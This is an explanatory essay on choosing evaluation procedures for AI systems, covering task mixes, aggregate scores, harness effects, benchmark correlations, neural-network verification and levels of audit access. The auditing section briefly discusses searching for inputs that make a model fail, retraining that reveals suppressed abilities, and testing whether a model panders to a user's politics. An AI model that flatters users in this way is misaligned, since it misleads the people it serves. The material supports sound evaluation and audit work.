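# Evaluating AI models for deployment: why performance depends on the task and how to choose evaluation procedures

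## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system for a particular use?

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how it behaves in order to decide whether and how to use it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed more than 125 papers, similarly defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, "to inform decisions about their use". The same term can refer to evaluations made for different decisions. Developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while companies that might adopt a system run them to find out whether it can take over certain tasks in their own organisation. A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

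Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out. Under this definition, evaluating a system's performance requires a stated purpose.

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise outside evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, because the purpose affects every later step, including scoring. In their example of a hiring tool, a business that worries about missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, while one that wants to filter out weak applicants should look at precision, the share of the tool's picks who are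 strong. The same tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other, even with the same CVs. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments, on the grounds that AI has too many uses for one fixed procedure to serve them all.

### What goes into an evaluation

A hypothetical insurer wants software to answer customer messages and has to choose between two products, system A and system B. Each product contains a *model*, which is only the trained network that turns incoming text into outgoing text. The *system* is what the insurer would deploy, and it consists of the model, its written instructions, its tools, the data it can look up and any checks on its answers. Many systems also have a *harness*, software that runs the model as an agent by giving it tools,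 a memory and a loop of steps.

As the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. A published score for the model inside system A is therefore weak evidence about system A. The insurer's instructions might confuse the model, or its claims database might supply the facts that the model lacks.

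A *task class* is a kind of work that the system will receive. This insurer's messages fall into three classes: routine questions ("Which form do I need?"), billing disputes, and urgent medical messages ("Does my policy cover the operation I am having tonight?"). The *task mix*, written p, is the share of each class in the intended use. An *item* is one case in a test, such as a complaint about a double charge with the account record it refers to. Anthropic calls an item a "task" and each attempt at one a "trial". Items should resemble the real work. For a customer-facing product, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends matching the wording, style of interaction and difficulty that actual customers bring.

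The *result score*, R, is the number that the evaluator gives to a system's result on an item. In the simplest scheme it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but deciding what counts as success takes thought. In an example from Anthropic, an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. The evaluator has to choose whether to score the conversation or the database. For a support conversation, the evaluator might also check whether the agent finished in under ten turns and kept a suitable tone, and then either require success on every criterion or require a weighted total to reach a threshold. Scoring rules can also be wrong. In a benchmark (a standard set of test items) of simulated customer service, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer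 better off than the expected answer would have.

Results also vary from run to run. A system might handle a billing complaint correctly in the morning and get the identical complaint wrong in the afternoon, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence of how well it works. The insurer wants to know the system's *expected performance*, which is the mean result score over all the randomness in the system, in the choice of items and in the scoring. Any real test only estimates this mean, but for simplicity the insurer example assumes that the true values are known.

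### Three ways to combine the results

Each task class has its own expected score, but the insurer has to make one choice. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, stated this problem formally in a 2014 lecture. The text in *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) later became a journal article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016).

He describes an application as a set of problems, M, and writes R(π, μ) for the measured result of system π on problem μ. Since the system, the problem or the measurement may involve chance, he uses the expected value, E[R(π, μ)]. The members of M can be single exercises or broader tasks. For the insurer, they are the three task classes, so the expected value also averages over the different messages within each class. The formulas are the same whether the evaluator gets R by analysing the system's code (white-box evaluation) or by observing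 its behaviour (black-box evaluation). There are three common ways to combine the results.

*Worst-case performance* is

$$\Phi_{min}(\pi, M) = \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

In words: find the expected score in every task class and keep the lowest.

*Best-case performance* is

$$\Phi_{max}(\pi, M) = \max_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

which keeps the highest instead.

*Average-case performance* is

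$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)] \times p(\mu)$$

The evaluator multiplies the expected score in each class by that class's share of the work, p(μ), and adds up the products. The shares sum to 1.

Suppose the two systems succeed at these rates:

| | Share of traffic (p) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 80% | 96% | 90% |
| Billing disputes | 15% | 90% | 88% |
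| Urgent medical messages | 5% | 60% | 85% |
| **Average case** | | **93.3%** | **89.5%** |
| **Worst case** | | **60%** | **85%** |
| **Best case** | | **96%** | **90%** |

System A's average is 0.80 × 96 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 76.8 + 13.5 + 3.0 = 93.3. System B's is 72.0 + 13.2 + 4.25 = 89.45. System A has the higher average and best-case score, but system B's worst-case score is 25 points higher than A's.

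Out of 10,000 messages, A mishandles 670 and B mishandles 1,055, so an insurer that wants the fewest mistakes should choose A. But A mishandles 200 urgent medical messages, compared with 75 for B. This difference barely affects the average because only a twentieth of the messages are urgent. Even if A failed every urgent message, its average would be 90.3%, still higher than B's. An insurer that cannot tolerate poor performance on any kind of message therefore has good reason to ignore the average and choose B.

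The average also depends on the choice of p. If the insurer builds a test with equal numbers of items from the three classes and reports the plain percentage correct, it has used a p of one third for each class, perhaps without noticing. A then scores 82.0% and B 87.7%, which reverses the ranking even though each system's success rate on each class is unchanged. The plain percentage would be a good average for an insurer whose customers send all three classes of message equally often.

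Changing M can matter just as much. If the insurer can reliably pick out urgent messages and pass them to its staff, only two task classes remain. A now does better on all three measures, with 90% against 88% in the worst case, 95.1% against 89.7% on average, and 96% against 90% in the best case. The insurer therefore no longer has to choose between judging by the average and judging by the worst case.

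"Worst case" here means the task class with the lowest expected score, a narrower meaning than in much of the literature. That score is a mean, so B could score 85% on urgent messages and still get a few particular ones wrong every time. Safety testers often look for such inputs by trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour, and Burden and colleagues treat this search for specific failures as a separate tradition within evaluation. The worst-case analysis that computer scientists apply to algorithms is different again. It tracks how running time grows with the size of the problem, whereas Hernández-Orallo notes that his formula has no term for size.

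The worst case therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work. Suppose the insurer splits its urgent messages into two equal groups, and B succeeds on 95% of one and 75% of the other. B's worst case falls from 85% to 75%, although B has not changed and its average is still 89.45%. Splitting a class can lower the worst case but never raise it, so worst-case figures are comparable only if they are based on the same classes.

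Few buyers care only about what a product does best, and best-case evaluations often happen by accident. Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who pick the test problems for their own method may in effect be running a best-case evaluation, whatever they call the result. A salesman who demonstrates system A on routine questions is doing the same. Best-case evaluation also has legitimate uses. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's draft guidance that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". For instance, somebody who fears that criminals will misuse a system needs to know how well it can do the dangerous task, rather than its typical score.

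An evaluator could also report a measure between the minimum and maximum, such as the median or the lowest tenth. With three task classes, the median is just the middle score (90% for A and 88% for B), so these measures become useful only when M is large.

All of these formulas need the scores to be *commensurable*, meaning that it makes sense to compare or add them. If R runs from 0 to 1 on one problem and from 0 to 10,000 on another, the second will dominate any average. Hernández-Orallo points out that this can be fine if both are in euros, because the larger numbers then matter more. Otherwise, someone has to put the scores on a common scale first. The insurer's percentages share a scale, but mishandling an urgent message is far worse than mishandling a routine one, and the insurer may want its scores to reflect that.

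In practice, evaluations usually summarise performance as an average. Burden and colleagues found that 57% of the papers they surveyed belonged to the benchmarking tradition, which typically reports aggregate figures such as mean accuracy. They also describe a more informative summary that gives performance as a function of some feature of the input, such as its difficulty. Evaluators can use this function to predict where a system will struggle, which they cannot do with a single number. It is also a step towards measuring something more general than success at a given job.

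### How well is the job done, and what can the system do?

The evaluations discussed so far are what Hernández-Orallo calls *task-oriented evaluation*, which measures how well a system does a particular job. He contrasts this with *ability-oriented evaluation*, which describes a system by its abilities "rather than by the tasks it is designed to solve", in the words of his journal article's abstract. He defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that allows it to perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being enough for it. For example, driving requires spatial ability, but many people with good spatial ability cannot drive.

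The difference matters in practice when the mix of test items changes. The reference entry *Evaluation*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues, gives the example of a system that can understand simple negation. If the test is filled with double negations, the system's performance drops, but its ability to handle simple negation stays the same. To use invented numbers, a system that correctly answers 95% of single-negation items and 40% of double-negation items would score 84% on a test with 20% double negations and 67.5% on a test with 50%. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the system had got worse.

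This makes abilities attractive to measure, since a measurement that holds when the test changes may also hold for new work. But abilities are much harder to measure, because the evaluator can observe a success rate but has to infer an ability, and the inference can be badly wrong. Hernández-Orallo describes how Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program in 2003, less than 1,000 lines long, that averaged 96 across twelve IQ tests, close to the human norm of 100. They had tailored it to kinds of question they had seen in advance, and they were clear that it was not intelligent. A century of research connects IQ items to broader abilities in people, but nobody had established that connection for machines, so the scores showed little more than that the program could answer those kinds of question.

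Hernández-Orallo proposed task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. This distinction worked well when most AI systems did one thing, but it fits less well now that companies build narrow products out of general-purpose models. Systems A and B might both contain a model that can write poetry and debug code, but those abilities are irrelevant to the insurer's job. The insurer knows what messages it receives and roughly in what proportions, so it can test the systems on that job directly. Measuring abilities becomes more useful as the job becomes harder to specify, for instance if the insurer plans to give the system new kinds of claim next year but cannot yet say which.

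## Why does the best system change from one task to another?

The insurer in the running example should choose system A based on the average, but another insurer offered the same two products could be right to choose B. Four factors can reverse a ranking like this. Systems have uneven strengths, so one can lead on billing disputes and trail on emergencies. The task mix determines how much each lead counts. A different result measure can reorder systems even if their outputs haven't changed, and a model that does well in one harness can do badly in another. These factors call for different corrections. A buyer who knows the success rates for each type of task can correct for the wrong mix with arithmetic, but needs to run new tests to find out how a different harness affects the results.

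### Uneven strengths and the task mix

Suppose a second insurer covers people with serious chronic illnesses, and its messages are 40% routine questions, 30% billing disputes and 30% urgent medical messages. If both systems keep their earlier success rates, A's average is 0.40 × 96 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 = 83.4%, and B's is 87.9%. B now leads, as it did when the three classes had equal weight in the first insurer's test.

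A is 6 points better than B on routine questions, 2 points better on billing disputes and 25 points worse on urgent messages. Its lead on the average is therefore

$$6\,p_{routine} + 2\,p_{billing} - 25\,p_{urgent}$$

which comes to +3.85 points for the first insurer and −4.5 for the second. If billing disputes stay at 15% of the traffic, the lead changes hands when urgent messages reach about 17%. An insurer with 5% urgent messages can be quite wrong about its own mix and still choose correctly, while one near 17% needs a careful count. If A were ahead in all three classes, no mix could put B in front. So a change of mix can only change the winner if each system is better at something.

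Real systems often perform very unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026) calls this second kind of work complex inference coding in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A team that gave the agents three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task would see a success rate of 65.5%, and a team with the opposite mix would see 38.5%. Both figures probably overstate the agents' ability somewhat, since researchers choose what to delegate and presumably hold back tasks that look hopeless.

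Hurricane forecasting is a milder example. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports verification data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Up to early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, but had predicted storm strength only about as well. A town therefore has good reason to prefer the DeepMind forecast for whether a storm is coming, but much less reason to prefer it for how hard the wind will blow.

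The differences can be extreme even between tasks that look alike. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) introduced KAMI, a test of routine office work built by Kamiwaza AI. Its 19 question templates cover handling files, extracting text, processing spreadsheet data and querying databases. The software fills each template with fresh random values 30 times so that models can't have memorised the answers, and most models took the resulting 570-item test eight times. On one database question, Qwen3 14B (with its reasoning mode off) was right in all 240 attempts and Llama 4 Maverick in 131. On one spreadsheet question, Maverick was right 161 times and Qwen3 14B never. Maverick scored higher overall, with 74.6% against 58.7%, but Qwen3 14B would be the better choice for a company that mostly needs the first kind of query.

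These are older models, but the ranking of newer ones also changes with the task. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sorting scattered records into folders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on threads from an issue tracker (72.9 against 62.5) but lower on meeting notes (48.8 against 53.2).

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

People sometimes explain this with the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Hernández-Orallo considers the theorems widely misunderstood, because people leave out their assumptions. People usually take them to mean that no method can be best at everything, and some have even concluded that AI research is futile.

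One theorem concerns prediction. A predictor sees the correct answers to some items and has to guess the answers to the rest. If every possible answer key for the unseen items is equally likely, whatever the predictor has already seen, then all predictors have the same expected accuracy on those items. In the notation used earlier, for any two predictors,

$$\Phi(\pi_A, M, p) = \Phi(\pi_B, M, p)$$

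where M contains every possible answer key and p gives each key the same weight.

Three unseen yes/no items are enough to see why. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible keys. Here is how many answers two different predictors get right under each:

| Answer key | Predictor 1 guesses yes, yes, yes | Predictor 2 guesses yes, no, yes |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 3 |
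| yes, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other predictor would also average 1.5. Whatever it guesses for an item, exactly four of the eight keys agree with the guess, so each item contributes half a correct answer on average. Studying a million earlier items would not help, because under this assumption they carry no information about the later ones.

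The other theorem concerns search, where a method looks for the best of several candidates by trying them one at a time without repeats. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, every order of opening them finds it on the second try on average. The theorem holds if shuffling the values among the candidates leaves a problem's probability unchanged, a condition called "block uniformity", so the problems need not all be equally likely. Hernández-Orallo writes that M must also be infinite, but as the example of the eight keys shows, a finite set is enough if it is complete.

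These assumptions describe real work poorly. Hernández-Orallo points out that they would require problems to arrive like a stream of random bits, with each problem exactly as likely as its opposite. At the insurer, a complaint about a double charge would be as likely to require changing an address as checking the account. Real problems come from physical laws, living creatures and human institutions, which produce regularities. He suggests that a more plausible p is a "universal distribution", which gives patternless problems less probability than those with short descriptions.

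Even a slight regularity breaks the tie. Suppose the earlier answers were mostly yes and such runs tend to continue, so that the key "yes, yes, yes" has a probability of 30% and the other seven have 10% each. Predictor 1 now expects 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 correct answers and predictor 2 expects 1.6, while a predictor that always guesses no expects 1.2. One method is simply better than the others on this mix of problems. (How much better varies by field. Hernández-Orallo notes that optimal methods can exist for inferring patterns from data, but that in optimisation the available gains seem to be very small.)

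So the theorems don't explain why A is worse than B at urgent messages, and they don't rule out a system that beats its rivals on every kind of message a particular insurer receives. The insurer has to run tests to find out whether such a system exists.

### The same outputs under a different measure

Developers often score a model on an intermediate step, while the user cares about a later result. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (Chan, Brookes and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the intermediate step with scores on the later result in ecology and biology.

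Ecologists estimate how many chimpanzees live in a forest from videos taken by automatic cameras, using the animals' distances from the camera. Chimpanzees that notice a camera may linger in front of it or avoid it, which biases the estimate, so an expert normally removes those clips. Chan and colleagues trained a classifier to do this instead. It reached 87.82% on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates the clips it should pick out from the rest. They then applied it to 413 videos from Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, filmed at locations absent from its training data, and ran the usual population analysis.

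The analysis estimated 1,680 chimpanzees when the expert selected the clips to remove and 2,029 when the classifier did, which is 20.77% higher. A different statistical assumption about how detection falls off with distance reduced the excess to 14.38%, with the same clips removed. The classifier was much better at recognising clips without a reaction (95.31%) than clips with one (73.95%), and the clips it missed stayed in the analysis. Under the original assumption, removing no clips would have given an estimate of 2,575, so the classifier eliminated about 60% of the excess over the expert-based estimate.

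This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The 95% intervals run from 578 to 3,235 for the expert's version and from 703 to 3,658 for the classifier's, so the gap of 349 animals is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. The gap is presumably less uncertain than the individual estimates because both versions use the same videos, but one set of videos can't establish that the classifier would overcount elsewhere. The size of the difference also depends on the final quantity, as the estimated density of chimpanzees per square kilometre, from the same clips, rose by only about 6%.

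The pigeon case is a clearer example because the best method changes with the error measure. Biologists work out where a pigeon is looking from the rotation of its head, which software infers from points such as the eyes and beak. Of the four methods that Chan and colleagues compared, one called LToHP located the points most accurately, with a median error of 4.12 mm against 5.28 mm for a method called 3D-DLC\*. But 3D-DLC\* had the lower median error in head rotation, at 3.34° against 3.61°. LToHP had the lower root-mean-square error in head rotation, which penalises large mistakes heavily, at 9.3° against 13.8°. To choose a method by its error in head rotation, a biologist therefore has to decide whether occasional large mistakes would ruin the study. The choice may not matter much here, since all four methods had median rotation errors below the 5° that Chan and colleagues consider acceptable.

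A mediocre score on the intermediate step can also be good enough. Chan and colleagues cite Whytock and others, whose classifier identified Central African mammals and birds correctly only 77.63% of the time. Yet its labels and an expert's led to equivalent conclusions about how many species were present, where they lived and when they were active.

### The same model in a different harness

Until recently, there was little data on how much of an agent's score comes from its model and how much from its harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, with matched tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, and four attempts at every task. The full study covers six benchmarks and 52,168 runs.

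Changing the harness could reverse the order of the models. On a set of 45 software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in the Codex CLI harness, but MiniMax won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spanning several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex CLI, even though all its Codex CLI runs ended normally and produced something the evaluator could score. Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes stated an intention to act and then took no action, but this happened in only 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs, and those runs scored hardly any worse than the others, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

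All sixteen pairings of model and harness took four of the benchmarks, so their published mean scores form a complete grid for each. Some of the spread in a grid comes from models that do better across the harnesses, and some from harnesses that help the models in general. The rest comes from particular pairings that do better or worse than those two averages predict, together with chance. A standard analysis of variance on the published means divides the spread as follows, in rounded percentages:

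| Benchmark | Kind of work | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Service requests over several turns | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Software repairs | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning with a lot of material in view | 9% | 67% | 23% |

How much of a score is due to the model therefore depends on the task. For service requests, a buyer could nearly ignore the harness. On LOCA-Bench, the choice of harness mattered far more than the choice of model, and MiniMax's scores ranged from 12.7% in Pi CLI to 87.0% in Codex CLI. These shares would differ with other models and harnesses, especially since each grid contains only sixteen scores.

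Ou and colleagues, however, found that the choice of harness made little difference on average in their record-sorting tasks. They paired nine models with five harnesses. The models' averages spanned about 27 points, while the average effect of each harness was below one point. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average score with all five harnesses. Sorting 36 to 60 short records into folders probably demands less of a harness than a long planning task does, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

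Details much smaller than a whole harness can also change a ranking. In one KAMI question, the model must find the words at two random positions in a text file. Llama 4 Scout, a middling model on the full test, got this right 80.0% of the time, while Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507, the overall winner, got it right 57.9% of the time. Roig traced many of Qwen's failures to the message "Code executed successfully with no output" from the tool that runs the model's code. The model sometimes responded as if the tool were broken and tried to count the words unaided, which never worked.

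Roig also added hints to a hard database question, advising models to look up the database's structure first, giving a confusing column a clearer name, and explaining that zero could be a legitimate answer. In one set of runs, the winning Qwen model fell from 71.7% to 56.2% with the hints, while an earlier release of the same model rose from 45.8% to 55.0%. The gap between them shrank from 26 points to about one. An insurer that compares two models using instructions written for one of them could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference in the models' ability.

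### How much is a general ranking worth?

These reversals might suggest that public rankings are useless to a buyer, and Roig comes close to saying so. He compared KAMI with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. The version he used combines ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and tool use. Both rankings put Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 first and Llama 3.1 8B last. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, second from bottom on the index, was second from top on KAMI with 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 23 on the index, against 30 for the much smaller Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, but beat it on KAMI by 73.4% to 59.9%. Roig concludes that the index is an unreliable guide to routine office work.

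His own tables support a milder conclusion. Across the 24 models that appear in both, the rank correlation between index and KAMI score is about 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It rises to about 0.86 without Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose index value was only an estimate, and Llama 3.1 70B. Leaving out two models because their rankings disagree is not a fair test, but it shows that the disagreement is concentrated in a few models whose two rankings differ widely. Even so, a buyer who used the index to draw up a shortlist might never have tried the second-best model for the job. Kamiwaza also has an interest in showing that businesses need a benchmark like its own.

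Larger datasets show stronger agreement between benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time.

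Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or customer service. Zhu also hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and allowing for three underlying factors instead of one raised this to 81%. The test was fairly favourable to prediction, because the eleven always included the other three work-related benchmarks.

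Other studies also found one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. But the second paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 deserves little weight, but it illustrates how scores on two tests can be almost unrelated even when one factor accounts for most of the variance overall.

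These correlations probably overstate how useful a ranking is to a buyer, because the models compared differ widely in age and strength. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which pushes all the correlations up. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. After he adjusted for date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. A general ranking is therefore good evidence that this year's leading model will beat a weak one from two years ago at answering an insurer's messages. But buyers more often choose between two strong models released within a few months of each other. For that choice, Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window and looking at the separate benchmark scores as well as the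 overall index.

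## When can a system be judged by its inner workings, and when only by its behaviour?

Every score compared so far came from running a system and observing its behaviour. White-box evaluation uses the system's inner workings to assess how well it will perform, which could reduce the need for such tests. However, researchers use the term for two activities that have little in common. In the older one, the evaluator derives performance from the system's code. In the newer one, the evaluator can examine a trained network's *weights* (the numbers that training sets), its *activations* (the intermediate numbers that it computes for a given input) and its *gradients* (which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). Even with access to every weight in a large network, an evaluator usually cannot derive how well it will perform.

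### Deriving performance from the program

Hernández-Orallo uses the term in the older way. Suppose the insurer's software looks up a customer's number in a sorted list of a million policy numbers. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty checks are enough for any sorted list of that length, and the insurer can know this without running the software.

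When a program's answers have to be exactly right, only the time and memory it needs are left to measure, which computational complexity theory studies. If approximate answers are acceptable, the analysis also covers the size of the error. There are complete results for some games. For example, Jonathan Schaeffer solved English draughts, so a program that follows his solution from the opening position cannot lose to any opponent. Other results about games hold only if the evaluator knows the opponent's algorithm as well as the program's.

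Hernández-Orallo argued that evaluating AI systems by their inner workings becomes difficult or impossible as they grow more complex and less predictable. Large neural networks are an extreme case. The code that runs one is short and readable, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and no line of it deals with a specific task such as resolving a billing dispute. The network's response to a dispute depends on its weights, and a model such as Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them.

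### What formal verification can prove

Researchers in *formal verification* try to recover this kind of guarantee for neural networks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1. It has two internal units, each of which outputs zero in place of any negative value:

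$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose someone needs a proof that the output y never exceeds 0.8. The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between −0.5 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is too loose to prove the claim, because it pairs the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single x produces both. The verifier therefore splits the problem at the point where the second unit switches on. Up to x = 0.5, h₂ is zero and y equals x, which is at most 0.5. Above that, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves that it stays below 0.8.

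Only one unit needed splitting here. Thirty such units can have 2³⁰ (more than a billion) combinations of on and off. Verifiers avoid examining most of these by computing tighter ranges and discarding whole groups of cases, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

An annual competition gives a fair idea of what researchers currently attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. One network, with five inputs and 13,000 parameters, helps aircraft avoid collisions. Another predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component, and the verifier has to show, for example, that the prediction stays in an expected range. For image classifiers, the verifier usually has to show that the label stays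 the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount.

The teams attempted networks of these sizes, but their tools do not settle every problem. A tool gains 10 points for a correct result, loses 150 for an incorrect one and scores nothing when it runs out of time. Verifying the 138-million-parameter network is also less impressive than it sounds, because some of the conditions let only a single pixel change. Language models are built on an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The image transformers proposed for testing these tools were deliberately kept small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Llama 3.3 70B is roughly a million times larger. These small transformers also label only about 60% of images correctly, and a verifier could prove that a network's label for a particular image is stable even though the label is wrong.

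For the insurer, specifying what to verify is a bigger obstacle than size, and a faster verifier would not remove it. Verification requires mathematical formulas for the range of inputs and the condition on the output. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for the set of all urgent medical messages, let alone the set of acceptable replies.

### Levels of access

The newer sense of white-box evaluation comes from the debate about auditing AI companies. The central paper is Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who distinguish these levels:

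| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis of the internals on the developer's machines, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | See the weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further |
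| Outside-the-box | Read the code, documents, training data, deployment details and results of internal tests |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the rest, since an evaluator could have every document about a model and no way to run it.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access helps most in the search for failures. An evaluator who has only outputs must guess which inputs will cause failures, while one who has gradients can calculate how to change an input to make failure more likely. This is a great advantage with images but a smaller one with text, because gradients describe small, continuous changes and words are discrete. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box searches are competitive with white-box ones on language models, but point out that the two approaches find different sorts of failure. An evaluator with white-box access can also disturb the activations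 directly, without finding an input that would do so. If the system still behaves well, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search among inputs.

Further training can reveal abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove, which matters if customers can retrain the model or somebody might steal it. An evaluator may also be able to read some of what a network represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to a user's politics. A black-box evaluator can only look for pandering in conversations. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to that fact.

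That would be strong evidence, but an evaluator will seldom get it. What users say about themselves helps a language model respond well, so a competent model is likely to keep track of it and the classifier will probably succeed. Its success would show only that the information is present, and the evaluator would still have to check whether the model acts on it.

Outside-the-box information can show auditors what the developer has already tested, so that they can test something else. It can also include training data, which may contain problems that nobody has yet seen in a model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or send analyses to the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

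### Is black-box auditing good enough?

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Much of the disagreement arises because she mostly has in mind systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets medical care, whereas Casper and colleagues concentrate on general-purpose models.

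The first disagreement is about coverage. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so Casper and colleagues say that black-box auditors have to choose inputs by rules of thumb and will miss unusual failures. O'Neil answers that she uses all the historical data she can get instead of inventing inputs, so she sees how the system treated actual people. If an insurer wants to know how many billing disputes a system resolves, or whether it serves customers with poor English worse, real messages are better evidence than any analysis of weights. But O'Neil's method needs a record of the system's decisions, which an insurer choosing between systems A and B has to create by running old messages through both. A log also contains few rare events. A failure that affects one message in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a log of 10,000 messages.

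Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's components separately, for instance the filter that checks a model's answers. O'Neil agrees, and says that this is no flaw because an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is somebody else's job. This is a sensible division of labour for an outside auditor or a regulator. The insurer, however, is both the auditor and the somebody else. System A fails 40% of urgent medical messages. If it does so because it looks up yesterday's copy of the claims database, a cheap repair might make it the better product on every measure, and the insurer would want to know that before choosing B. (It could find out from the record of A's database queries, without seeing any weights.)

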